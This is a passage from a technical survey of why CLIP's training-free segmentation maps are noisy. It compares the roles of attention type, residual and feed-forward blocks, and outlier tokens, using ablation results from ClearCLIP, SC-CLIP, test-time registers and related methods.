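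*ResCLIP* (2024) points out that self-self attention connects patches that resemble each other, but parts of the same object, such as a dog's nose and tail, may look different. Query-key attention can link unlike patches, and in CLIP's intermediate layers it still follows objects fairly well, so ResCLIP combines query-key attention from those layers with self-self attention in the last one. SCLIP's tests suggest that the choice of layers matters, since using attention from layer 7 alone scored only 21.9 on VOC, half the score for layer 3.

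*CorrCLIPv2* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that self-self attention still links patches of different classes because CLIP's patch vectors aren't consistent within an object. If a brown dog and a brown sofa have similar vectors, comparing those vectors more carefully won't separate the two. CorrCLIPv2 instead takes regions from a separate mask generator and sets the attention weights between different regions to zero. *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) divides training-free methods mainly into those that build the attention from CLIP's own vectors and those that borrow it from another vision model.

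A result from Hajimiri and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption behind all these proposals, that the attention weights are the main fault. When they kept CLIP's original query-key attention and removed only the residual addition and the feed-forward step from the last block, the mean rose from 13.6 to 29.7. Replacing the attention and keeping the rest of the block raised it by less.

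## Third view: the residual stream and feed-forward blocks bring in the noise

A patch's final token is the sum of three terms: the token as it enters the last block, the attention result and the feed-forward output. According to the third view, only the attention result is useful for a map, and the other two terms add noise that obscures it. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues for this view by comparing each term with text separately.

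### Splitting the last block

Write $x_i$ for patch $i$'s token as it enters the last block (the residual) and $a_i$ for the result of the original query-key attention. Lan and colleagues labelled COCO-Stuff images with ViT-B/16, using each vector on its own:

| Vector compared with the class names | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Residual plus attention result, $x_i+a_i$ | 4.4 |
| Residual alone, $x_i$ | 0.01 |
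| Attention result alone, $a_i$ | 11.6 |

The attention result scores more than twice as high without the residual as with it. The residual alone scores lower than random labels, which would get about 0.3 if the 171 classes were equally common. Giving every patch the name of a single class that covers 2% of the pixels would score about 0.01. The residual therefore probably assigns the same few names everywhere.

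The residual does contain the local information, but $W_{VO}$ has to transform it before the joint-space projection $P$ can use it. The last block computes its values from the residual, and MaskCLIP labels patches far better than the plain map does by using each patch's own value. Lan and colleagues' conclusion that the residual contains less local information therefore doesn't follow.

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, sent patch tokens from each layer through the last block's value path and checked how often the best-matching class name was right. Accuracy rose with depth but improved little over the later layers, so tokens from well before the last block already contain most of what the value path can match to text.

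### A few very large channels

To find out what is wrong with the residual, Lan and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO. They turned all entries of a layer's patch tokens into probabilities with one softmax and computed the normalised entropy:

$$H(X)=-\frac{1}{\log(n d)}\sum_{i,c}p_{ic}\log p_{ic},\qquad p_{ic}=\frac{e^{X_{ic}}}{\sum_{j,m}e^{X_{jm}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches, $d$ is the number of channels and $X_{ic}$ is the value of channel $c$ at patch $i$. An entropy near 1 means the entries are similar, and one near 0 means a few of them dominate. In DINO, the entropy hardly changes from layer to layer. In CLIP, the entropy of the residual falls to almost zero from the middle layers on, while the entropy of the attention result stays near 1.

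This measure mostly detects extreme values. With 196 patches and 768 channels, a single entry that exceeds all others by 20 gets more than 99.9% of the probability. Lan and colleagues also report the maxima directly. In CLIP's residual, the maximum grows to nearly 90 times its early-layer value, and the largest values lie in the same few channels for most patches.

Such channels make different patches look alike. The vectors (90, 1, 0) and (90, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first entry it is 0. This example leaves out the final layer normalisation, which rescales each channel and could shrink the largest ones, so the raw values don't show how much these channels affect the comparison with text.

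In another test, Lan and colleagues removed the residual's channels from largest to smallest. The mean over the eight test sets reached 38.1 once 70% of the channels were gone, and did not change when they removed the rest. Normalising the residual, which makes it much smaller, also gave 38.1 without removing any channels. The residual is therefore harmful mainly because it is so large.

### ClearCLIP's three changes

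ClearCLIP changes only the last block. It removes the residual addition and the feed-forward step, and replaces query-key attention, normally with query-query attention. The final normalisation, the projection and the comparison with texts are unchanged. Lan and colleagues tested the two removals on ViT-B/16 with query-query attention already in place. The means cover the five datasets without a background class.

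| Residual | Feed-forward step | VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 68.4 | 20.8 | 7.6 | 27.3 |
| kept | removed | 62.8 | 19.5 | 6.9 | 25.9 |
| removed | kept | 77.6 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 33.7 |
| removed | removed | 80.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 |

Removing the feed-forward step helps only after the residual is removed. Lan and colleagues explain that the step was trained on the sum $x_i+a_i$, so without the residual its input is a kind of vector that never occurred in training. If so, the feed-forward step does harm mostly because the residual has been removed.

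SCLIP's published lead over ClearCLIP on VOC with background seems to come from the wording of its class list. In the ClearCLIP paper, Lan and colleagues reran SCLIP without its renamed classes, and its score fell from 59.1 to 51.4, slightly below ClearCLIP's 51.8.

### The case against the feed-forward blocks

In CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues blame the feed-forward blocks more directly. They projected the output of every attention and feed-forward block at the class token into the joint space and computed its cosine with the names of the objects in the picture. On VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16, the last feed-forward output had a mean cosine of 0.1231, clearly lower than even the cosine between CLIP's final image vector and the names of objects that aren't in the picture. The first three feed-forward blocks had cosines about equal to the final vector's cosine with those absent names.

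Li and colleagues infer that feed-forward blocks push the features towards wrong labels, but they compared the blocks' outputs only with the correct names. An output with a cosine of 0.12 to the correct names and 0.10 to the wrong ones would help the model choose correctly. They also took the measurement at the class token, so it provides little evidence about patches.

Their ablation on PASCAL Context tests maps instead. A parallel path that collects only feed-forward outputs has a mean score contrast of −4.28%, compared with 34.32% for a path that collects only the new attention outputs. A path that collects both apparently scores 32.30%. The feed-forward outputs are nearly useless for locating objects, but adding them to the new attention outputs lowers the contrast by only about two points.

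Liu and colleagues replaced the last feed-forward block's output at every patch with its average over the image. This keeps what the block adds to every patch alike and removes the differences between patches. With ViT-B/16, the share of objects whose top patch lay in the correct box fell slightly, from 19.9% to 18.1%, so the differences this block adds between patches don't cause the inversion.

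### Does the original attention find the object?

According to the second view, query-key attention brings in the noise. Liu and colleagues tested this directly by analysing the last block with the same three COCO measures as for the patch contributions.

| Vectors compared with the text | Right name, B/16 | Top patch in box, B/16 | Inside − outside, B/16 | Right name, L/14 | Top patch in box, L/14 | Inside − outside, L/14 |
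|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the block (residual) | 5.2% | 15.7% | −0.013 | 0.9% | 12.2% | −0.014 |
| Original attention result | 35.7% | 48.9% | 0.091 | 37.9% | 55.5% | 0.111 |
| Residual plus attention result | 15.1% | 19.2% | −0.043 | 9.9% | 13.8% | −0.048 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.4% | 26.2% | 0.002 | 3.2% | 26.4% | 0.013 |
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% | −0.042 | 8.7% | 14.0% | −0.048 |

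In the unmodified attention result, the highest-scoring patch falls inside the right box about half the time, and the scores aren't inverted. Adding the residual undoes most of this. The patches must differ enough in what they attend to for object patches to collect more from the object. If every patch collected the same mixture of values, as SCLIP's examples suggest, the attention result would be the same everywhere and couldn't locate anything.

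Yet replacing query-key attention also helps a great deal when the residual stays. The ClearCLIP paper has the scores to compare both repairs on ViT-B/16, again as means over five datasets:

| Attention in the last block | Residual and feed-forward kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Each repair alone gains about 15 points. Together they gain 24.9, less than the sum of 29.7, so they partly fix the same problem. Both probably affect how much the attention result counts relative to the residual, which depends on the result's length. Values that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.1, while the average of 100 nearly identical ones has a length close to 1. Self-self attention averages similar patches, so its result tends to be longer and counts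 for more when the block adds it to the residual.

Two of Lan and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. Across the attention types they compared, mIoU tended to rise with the norm of the attention result. They also multiplied the attention result by a factor $\alpha$ before adding it to the residual:

$$x_i+\alpha\,a_i$$

Larger values of $\alpha$ improved the results for every type of attention, and values below 1 made them worse. SCLIP's doubled weights work roughly like $\alpha=2$, which probably explains part of its success.

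Length can't explain all of it, though. Without the residual, the final normalisation removes the effect of each patch vector's overall length, yet query-query attention still beats query-key attention by 9.9 points. That difference must come from which patches share information, which is the second view's explanation. Both views are therefore partly right on ViT-B/16.

The same account helps explain why studies disagree about the best projection. Value-value attention beat query-query by 12 points on VOC in the previous section's like-for-like comparison, which kept the residual. With the residual removed, Lan and colleagues found query-query best in most cases. They note that value-value attention produces a longer output vector, which helps only if there is a residual to outweigh.

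The third view doesn't explain one pattern in Liu and colleagues' numbers. If a large residual merely outweighed the attention result, the combined gap between inside and outside should lie between −0.013 and 0.091. It is −0.043, lower than the gap for either part, and ViT-L/14 shows the same pattern.

Differences in length between patches could produce this inversion. Suppose the residual has length 10 and is perpendicular to both the text and the attention result. On the object, the attention result has length 2 and a cosine of 0.30 with the text. Off the object, it has length 4 and a cosine of 0.20. The attention result alone has a higher cosine on the object, but its dot product with the text is 0.6 on the object and 0.8 off it. Adding the residual changes the cosines to about 0.06 and 0.07, which inverts the map. This would require background patches to have longer attention results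 than object patches, which neither paper measures.

CLIP's ResNets are also a problem for this view. Their plain maps are inverted too, and changing the attention in the final pooling layer corrects this. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* points out that this layer has no residual connection, so a residual in the last step can't cause the inversion in the ResNets. It also isn't clear why query-key attention should locate objects in the transformers but not in the ResNets.

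### Values that fail one test and pass another

In the same COCO probe, the top patch from the last layer's values in ViT-B/16 fell in the right box only 21.8% of the time, and the gap between inside and outside the box was 0.000. MaskCLIP nevertheless segments images from the value path. Liu and colleagues' own segmentation test supports this approach, with plain values reaching a mean mIoU of 26.3, compared with 11.9 for the final patch tokens.

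Pointing ranks the places in an image for one word, while segmentation ranks the class names at one place. A score component that varies between patches but not between texts would therefore worsen only the pointing results. This doesn't explain the naming results, because choosing a name for a box also means ranking class names, and there the values did worse than the final patch tokens (8.4% against 11.3%).

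The final normalisation is another possible difference. Liu and colleagues include it in the segmentation pipeline but don't mention it for the values in the probe. Their formula for the patch contributions also omits it, yet the contributions did very well, so its absence alone is unlikely to ruin the values.

The attention layer's output projection is a better candidate. MaskCLIP and Liu and colleagues' segmentation pipeline both apply it to the values, but for the probe, Liu and colleagues describe the values only as merged across heads and projected into the joint space. In ViT-B/16, the merged values have 768 entries, the same number as the residual stream, so multiplying them directly by $P$ would not raise an error. The result would be nearly meaningless, because $P$ is meant for vectors that have already passed through the output projection. One would expect a gap of exactly 0.000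 from such vectors. A fixed preference for a few names could produce the 8.4% naming accuracy, even though a random guess among COCO's 80 categories would be right only 1.25% of the time, because some categories are much more common than others.

A separate test on boxes also suggests that the probe used a different kind of value vector. In the caption test of *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, the value-only version with ViT-B/16 chose the right caption for a box 19.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the unmodified last block. Values did much better than final patch tokens, the opposite of the COCO probe's result. The probe's low scores are weak evidence against the value path until someone repeats it with the output projection clearly included.

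### Why larger models often do worse

ViT-L/14 classifies images better than ViT-B/16, but its plain maps are worse. In Lan and colleagues' evaluation, the five-dataset mean of unmodified CLIP falls from 12.6 to 5.4 with the larger model. Replacing the attention doesn't reliably help either, as Zohra and colleagues show by changing one part of the last block at a time:

| Last block | VOC, B/16 | Context, B/16 | ADE20K, B/16 | VOC, L/14 | Context, L/14 | ADE20K, L/14 |
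|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (query-key) | 13.35 | 8.11 | 1.74 | 6.48 | 3.91 | 0.92 |
| Query-query attention | 33.21 | 21.77 | 5.69 | 6.11 | 4.45 | 0.94 |
| Value-value attention | 45.27 | 28.43 | 13.20 | 24.55 | 16.33 | 6.19 |
| Query-key, no feed-forward step | 13.79 | 8.46 | 1.45 | 7.44 | 4.38 | 1.06 |
| Query-key, no residual | 30.41 | 16.45 | 5.90 | 8.33 | 5.67 | 2.31 |
| Query-key, neither | 31.30 | 21.28 | 8.20 | 33.98 | 21.19 | 8.79 |

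With ViT-B/16, switching to value-value attention in an otherwise unchanged block works better than keeping the original attention and removing the residual and feed-forward step. With ViT-L/14, removing that step works better on all three datasets. Query-query attention more than doubles the smaller model's scores but barely changes the larger model's.

Lan and colleagues argue that the residual in ViT-L/14 has a much larger norm, so a better attention result still disappears when the two are added. The last row of the table supports this, since the two models score about the same with their original attention once the residual and the feed-forward step are removed. Liu and colleagues' probe results are also consistent with it. ViT-L/14's attention result finds the right box more often than ViT-B/16's, but its final patch tokens find it less often. The larger model evidently locates objects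 at least as well as the smaller one, but its last block hides more of the result.

Removing the residual alone raises ViT-L/14's VOC score only from 6.48 to 8.33. The feed-forward step has to be removed too, probably because it works badly on the unfamiliar input. In the caption test, however, removing the residual alone raises ViT-L/14's score from 6.8% to 21.6%. Zohra and colleagues don't explain why the feed-forward step ruins patch labels but not the choice of a caption for a box.

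Lan and colleagues also removed both parts from three earlier methods while keeping each method's own attention. The values are means over the five datasets without a background class.

| Method | B/16, original | B/16, both removed | L/14, original | L/14, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 29.3 | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| SCLIP | 35.2 | 37.0 | 23.6 | 34.7 |
| GEM | 37.2 | 37.8 | 31.7 | 33.8 |

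MaskCLIP's original score with ViT-B/16 comes from another paper, so its gain of 1.3 points may not be reliable. With both parts removed, MaskCLIP scores equally well with either model, which suggests that the values in ViT-L/14 match the class names as well as those in ViT-B/16. SCLIP, GEM and ClearCLIP still score two to four points lower with the larger model (34.5 against 37.5 for ClearCLIP). These methods average similar patches, so the larger model's remaining disadvantage probably comes from the similarities between patches.

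Even in its original form, GEM handles ViT-L/14 much better than SCLIP does. Its parallel path, like CLIP Surgery's, leaves out the later feed-forward blocks. When CLIP Surgery outlines known concepts with the larger model, its mIoU falls only from 55.78 to 54.47 on VOC 2012 and rises from 35.23 to 37.67 on COCO. Both methods may hold up because the later feed-forward blocks produce much of the oversized residual, which a parallel path would avoid.

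Methods that take outlines from a second vision model may not do worse with larger CLIP models. *OV-Stitcher* (2026), which combines CLIP's values with features from DINO, compares two sizes of MetaCLIP. The larger one is better on all six scores listed, by 0.1 to 5.2 points. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports that two methods of this kind lose about 4.5 points when ViT-B/32 replaces the default ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32 differs mainly in its coarser patches, so the drop is limited evidence about the effect of model size.

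Zhou, Jiang and Zhu used the cosine similarity between two patch tokens to predict whether the patches belong to the same class, at every layer before the last. The predictions improve through the early layers, then get sharply worse over the last two of these layers in ViT-B/16 and the last seven in ViT-L/14. A method that averages similar patches in the last block of ViT-L/14 therefore starts from tokens that have been losing their differences over more layers than in ViT-B/16.

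Their remedy gives the residual more weight before the last block, where it preserves the differences between patches that the late layers erode. This is compatible with ClearCLIP, which gives the residual less weight in the last block, where it interferes with matching the vector to a text. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu attribute part of the erosion to a few abnormal tokens that draw attention from almost every patch.

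## Fourth view: a few outlier tokens spread image-wide information

From about the middle of CLIP's image encoder onwards, a few patch tokens have very long vectors, receive attention from almost every other token, and hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. According to the fourth view, these outlier tokens harm a map by showing up as stray spots and by passing the same image-wide content to every patch that attends to them. The damage would then begin several layers before the last block, the focus of the second and third views.

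### Finding the outliers

The simplest test for an outlier token is the length, or norm, of its vector. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) count a patch token of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 as an outlier if its norm exceeds 75. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) take the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model they study. A percentile cutoff selects tokens even in a network without real outliers, so it can't prove that outliers exist.

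Outlier tokens also receive high attention from all tokens. Column $j$ of an attention matrix holds the weights that all tokens give to token $j$, so an outlier appears as a bright column. In *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Shao, Tian and colleagues call such tokens "global patches" and report seeing them in layers 6 to 11 of ViT-B/16, and somewhat less in the last layer.

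The softmax lets one token crowd out the rest. Suppose a patch scores an outlier 6 points above each of the 195 other patches. The outlier then gets $e^6\approx 403$ times the weight of any single patch, which is

$$\frac{403}{403+195}\approx 67\%$$

of the total. If every patch does this, two thirds of every patch's attention result come from the same token, and the patches grow more alike with each layer.

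Outliers mostly lie where the picture has little detail. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the first linear layer, before any attention. In DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as normal tokens to lie in low-information areas, and the plots for OpenCLIP's ViT-B looked similar. Shao and colleagues noticed more global patches in images with large areas of sky or sea. They suggest that it is easier for the class token to gather information from a few summaries than from 196 patches, most of which contain nothing that would appear in a caption.

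### From trained registers to test-time registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues described these tokens in 2023, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They interpreted the tokens as a kind of memory, in which the network stores image-wide information by overwriting redundant patches. When they trained the network with a few extra input tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, the outliers disappeared from the patches. Adding registers this way requires training from scratch, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to use CLIP's published weights.

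Jiang and colleagues found a way to avoid the training. They tracked the largest patch norm through the layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped after the feed-forward block of layer 6 (counting from 0), and the class token's strong attention to single patches began right after that. Fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active at the outlier positions.

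Because each neuron writes a fixed vector, a huge activation at one patch makes that token long, always in the same direction. To find these "register neurons", Jiang and colleagues average each neuron's activation over all outlier positions and keep the ten highest from the layers before the outliers emerge. They then append an extra token $r$, set to zero at the input, and redirect each register neuron's activations $p_i$:

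$$p_r\leftarrow\max_i p_i,\qquad p_i\leftarrow 0\ \text{ for } i\neq r$$

The extra token becomes the outlier, and no outliers remain among the patches. The same method can move the outlier to any chosen patch. Copying the same high activations into random neurons doesn't have this effect, which is convincing evidence that the register neurons control where outliers appear.

The network also depends on its outliers. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. When they instead moved the neurons' activations to an extra token, accuracy stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14.

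Another experiment shows that a patch loses its own content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written the name of another object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the share of images that CLIP misclassified because of the writing fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing instead lowered it to 7.6%. An outlier patch's score in a map therefore provides almost no information about that place in the picture.

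### What the extra token improves

Jiang and colleagues tested the extra token, which they call a test-time register, on several tasks:

| Task | OpenCLIP | With register | DINOv2 | With register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining from class-token attention, mIoU | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| Same task, average precision | 79.2 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Same task, pixel accuracy | 76.0 | 74.2 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
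| ADE20K with a trained linear layer, mIoU | 40.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2012 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 57.9 |

Object discovery finds objects from the similarities between patches, without any labels, and is scored by the percentage of images with a correct box. DINOv2 gains 21 points on this task, while OpenCLIP does not improve. OpenCLIP clearly improves only at outlining objects from the class token's attention, a map that involves no text, and even there its pixel accuracy falls by almost two points.

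These results suggest that outliers disturb CLIP's attention much more than they disturb the content of its other patches. They don't show that a plain map would improve, since none of the tasks compares patches with words. Jiang and colleagues observe that OpenCLIP's value projection already suppresses much of the background noise, and they cite Darcet and colleagues' suggestion that the outliers may lie in directions that this projection maps to zero.

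If that is right, a patch that attends to an outlier would receive very little, rather than something misleading. Its attention result would be a short vector, so the residual would make up more of the block's sum. Outliers would then contribute to the fault described under the third view without spreading much information themselves.

### The reassessment of March 2026

Darcet and colleagues based several of their claims on DINOv2, so Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the tests on other models, including OpenCLIP. They found that tokens with long vectors aren't always the ones that receive strong attention. In DINOv2-L, a patch can dominate the attention map and still have a vector of normal length. A method that selects tokens by vector length may therefore replace different tokens from one that selects them by attention.

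Model size doesn't determine how many outliers a model has either. OpenCLIP's ViT-B has at least as many outliers as the much larger ViT-H, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to models with more than 300 million parameters. The original DINO has no outliers.

To find out what outliers contain, Baxevanakis and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The values for OpenCLIP's ViT-B are:

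| Task | Normal token | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the image's ImageNet class | 59.22% | 69.48% | 75.77% |
| Reconstructing the patch's pixels, error | 572.54 | 983.69 | – |
| Naming the patch's exact position | 6.76% | 8.19% | – |
| Average distance from the true position, in patches | 3.87 | 6.38 | – |

The first two rows agree with the memory interpretation. The pixel result is especially informative because outliers tend to lie in uniform areas, which should be easy to reconstruct.

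The position results are less clear. Baxevanakis and colleagues say they prioritise exact accuracy, and by that measure the outliers do slightly better, although the paper counts OpenCLIP as support for the opposite conclusion. The average distance does support that conclusion, because the outliers' 6.38 is worse than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre of the image. Both results could be true if outliers in OpenCLIP tend to appear in a few typical positions, which a linear model could learn to guess without any local information in the token.

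### Nearly the same vector in every image

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu identify outliers by another property, which is that a few channels hold nearly all of a token's length. They measure this with the Hoyer score. For a token $x$ with $D$ channels,

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{D}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D}-1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. The score is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry isn't zero.

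They also found that outliers from different positions, layers and images have a cosine similarity above 0.98 with each other. They conclude that outliers mainly act as a bias, a constant that the network adds to every image to help align it with text. Jiang and colleagues' neurons would produce this pattern because each neuron always writes the same vector.

Outlier tokens can be nearly the same in every image and still carry information about each one. Suppose each outlier is the sum of a common vector of length 1 and an image-specific vector of length $\rho$, perpendicular to the common one and to those of other images. The cosine between outliers from two different images is then $1/(1+\rho^2)$, which equals 0.98 for $\rho\approx 0.14$, so the measurement is compatible with an image-specific part one seventh as long as the common part. Because outliers are so long, this part may be large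 enough for a linear model to predict the class from it.

The large channels can also be traced to the weights. In GCLIP, Wang, Yan and Kang found that the last linear layer of the later feed-forward blocks has much larger weights for certain output channels than for the rest. They scale these weights down to the average of the other channels. The values of patches on the same object then become more similar, and those of patches on different objects less so. This needs no training but changes CLIP's published weights.

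### Replacing outliers with their neighbours

Three segmentation methods replace the outlier tokens with values derived from the surrounding patches. They differ mainly in how they choose these tokens and how many layers they apply the replacement to.

SC-CLIP (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*) replaces outliers among the tokens that enter the last block. It finds them with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a token is in feature space with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. The ten most isolated tokens by this measure, about 5% of the total, are each replaced with the average of the normal tokens among their eight neighbours in the image. SC-CLIP always replaces ten tokens, so an image with two real outliers also loses eight normal tokens.

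SFP, from Jin, Yu and colleagues, in *Feature Purification Matters* (2025), replaces outliers after every layer, so that they can't influence the layers that follow. It has no fixed number. Patch $i$ counts as an outlier if the class token gives it more attention than it gives itself:

$$A_{ii}<A_{0i}$$

This needs no tuning, but it may also catch useful patches. For example, a patch on a dog's face would count as an outlier if it received 3% of the class token's attention and 2% of its own.

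LHT-CLIP, by Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, replaces tokens whose Hoyer score is above 0.5, again just before the last block. The method's average score is the same for every threshold they tried from 0.4 to 0.8, so outliers evidently form a distinct group in CLIP.

CLIPtrase, the method of Shao and colleagues, averages query-query, key-key and value-value cosines and groups the patches into clusters that vote on a common label. It then discards the global patches from the clusters. The published rule keeps a patch if its average similarity to all patches is no higher than its similarity to itself. A patch's cosine similarity to itself is always 1, the maximum, so the rule as written would keep every patch. The method they ran must therefore differ from the published rule.

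All four papers have an ablation that isolates the outlier step. The values are mean mIoU with ViT-B/16.

| Method | Test sets in the mean | Without outlier step | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-CLIP | 5 | 36.7 | 37.9 | 1.2 |
| SFP | 2 | 36.9 | 39.2 | 2.3 |
| LHT-CLIP | 4 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 0.5 |
| CLIPtrase | 4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 |

The means cover different datasets, so they aren't comparable. SC-CLIP and LHT-CLIP both start from SCLIP's attention without the residual and the feed-forward step. On the three datasets they share, SC-CLIP gains 0.7 to 1.1 points and LHT-CLIP gains 0.4 to 0.7. SFP, which starts from ClearCLIP, gains 3.1 points on VOC and 1.5 on ADE20K.

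These gains are small next to the 15 points that ClearCLIP gets from either of its two main repairs. However, all four methods had already replaced the last layer's attention before they removed any outliers, so the ablations measure only the harm that outliers still do after that change. Outliers would do more harm in unmodified CLIP if much of it comes through query-key attention.

### Where the gain comes from

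Replacing an outlier could help because other patches stop attending to it, or only because the outlier's own patch gets a sensible label. Bai and colleagues tried several replacements, and their results favour the second explanation. Using the average of the whole image should stop the unwanted attention about as well as using the neighbours, but it lowers mean mIoU from 36.7 to 36.1, while the neighbours raise it to 37.9. The ten replaced patches cover about 5% of the image, so labelling them better could plausibly raise mIoU by about a point.

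A test by Shao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They let each patch attend only to patches of its own true class, which removes every link to an outlier in a region of another class. The mean rose only from 36.9 to 37.7, so once self-self attention is in place, the wrong links that remain in the last layer do little harm.

The damage from earlier layers is harder to undo, because the normal tokens have already absorbed the outliers' content. Bai and colleagues, like Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, tested how well the similarity between two patches predicts whether they share a class. CLIP's middle layers score 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is close to DINO's 0.77, but the score drops to 0.66 in CLIP's last layer. SC-CLIP therefore uses the similarities from the middle layers to average the late tokens and to supplement the last layer's attention. It also passes the sum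 of the middle layers' tokens through the last block and adds the result to the normal output. Together these steps add 3.3 points, nearly three times the gain from replacing outliers.

The extra weight that LHT-CLIP gives the residual before the last block serves the same purpose. In layers 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16, it adds the residual $x$ and the attention result $a$ with unequal weights:

$$\hat z=(1+\alpha)\,x+(1-\alpha)\,a,\qquad \alpha=0.1$$

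It does the same with the feed-forward output. This reweighting alone raises the mean from 27.5 to 28.1. LHT-CLIP also ranks all 144 attention heads by how well their outputs separate classes, averages the outputs of the best ten, and uses the resulting similarities between patches to smooth the tokens. This smoothing alone raises the mean to 28.4. Adding the outlier step to the other two raises the score by only 0.3 points, from 28.9 to 29.2. Ranking the heads requires images with pixel labels, so LHT-CLIP isn't strictly free of supervision, even though it trains no weights.

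### Can one remove them earlier?

The papers disagree about whether removing outliers from layer 6 on helps more than removing them at the end, as it should if that is where they start to cause harm. When Bai and colleagues replaced outliers from layer 6 to the end, the VOC score fell from 58.2 to 45.6, and when they started at layer 9, it fell to 8.1. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu also report a drop when they replace outliers before the second-last layer. But Jin and colleagues replace them after every layer and get the largest gain of all.

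Bai and colleagues attribute their result to the changed features, which the later layers weren't trained on. This can't be the full explanation, since starting at layer 1 changes more layers than starting at layer 9 but gives a much better score (33.5). Jiang and colleagues' finding that the network depends on its outliers fits the result somewhat better, because the later layers lose something they rely on. It's still unclear why SFP avoids this problem. Its rule may select different tokens or leave enough of the real outliers in place.

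A test-time register avoids the dilemma because it removes the outliers from the image but keeps them available to the network. None of these segmentation methods uses one. Combining a register with a repaired last block would test the fourth view more cleanly than any of the ablations above.

Unlike most earlier methods, SC-CLIP and SFP work better with the larger encoder. SC-CLIP's mean over the eight test sets rises from 43.9 with ViT-B/16 to 45.2 with ViT-L/14, whereas ClearCLIP's falls from 39.2 to 36.5 in the same evaluation. Neither paper tests the outlier step separately on the larger model, so the improvement may come from the use of earlier layers.

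### The case for keeping image-wide information

GCLIP keeps some image-wide context on purpose, by adding attention from earlier blocks. To choose these blocks, Wang, Yan and Kang look for the first block $g$ in which a global token appears. They then average that block's attention with the next block's and with the query-query attention of the last block $f$:

$$A=\tfrac13\left(A_g^{qk}+A_{g+1}^{qk}+A_f^{qq}\right)$$

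Each patch thus attends partly to similar patches and partly to the global tokens. GCLIP beats ClearCLIP by 3.7 points of mIoU on Cityscapes.

This could help with labelling every pixel. Suppose a patch of brown fur scores 0.21 for "cow" and 0.20 for "dog". If the global tokens add 0.01 to "cow" and 0.05 to "dog", because the picture as a whole looks like a dog, the patch gets the right label. Such a hint about what is in the picture is valuable when there are 171 candidate classes and most are absent from any given image. But it adds roughly the same amount to every patch, so it won't help to outline a dog already known to be there, and it may cause a small object to be mislabelled.

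The improvement needn't come from the global tokens, though. Attention still follows objects fairly well in the blocks where these tokens first appear, and ResCLIP borrows attention from intermediate layers for this reason. GCLIP's fusion would pick up this object structure along with the global tokens.

### Isolated spots or whole backgrounds?

Outliers are a natural explanation for isolated spots because they are few, they lie in dull parts of the picture, and their content has little to do with their position. They could also explain part of CLIP's poor pointing accuracy, since a single high-scoring patch can put the map's peak in the wrong place.

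The outlier tokens are too few to invert a map by themselves. Suppose a dog fills 40 of 196 patches, ten outliers in the background score 1.0, and all other patches average 0.30. The background then averages about 0.345, and the mean score contrast is −4.5%. Li and colleagues measured contrasts from −16.7% to −23.4% for ViT-B/16.

Outliers could still invert the map indirectly, by changing the other patches. But if all patches absorbed the outliers' content equally, the map would only flatten, so an inversion would require background patches to absorb more of it than object patches do. This is conceivable, because outliers carry information about the image's class, and a lawn patch that copied it would start to match "dog". It would also fit the lazy aggregation that Shi and colleagues describe. But nobody seems to have measured whether background patches attend to outliers more than object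 patches do.

Several earlier results are evidence against outliers being the main cause of the inversion. In Liu and colleagues' probe, the last block's original attention result scored higher inside the object's box than outside it, even with the outliers still in place. CLIP's ResNets also have inverted maps, even though their image positions can't attend to one another before the final pooling layer. Li and colleagues also found an inverted map with an encoder initialised from DINO. Baxevanakis and colleagues see no outliers in DINO, though the encoder's later training might have created some.

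The image encoder never receives the text, so an outlier token stays in the same place whatever word we search for. If its vector is close to text vectors in general, it will produce the same bright spot for "dog", "sofa" and an empty text, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found.

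## Fifth view: part of the noise comes from the texts being compared

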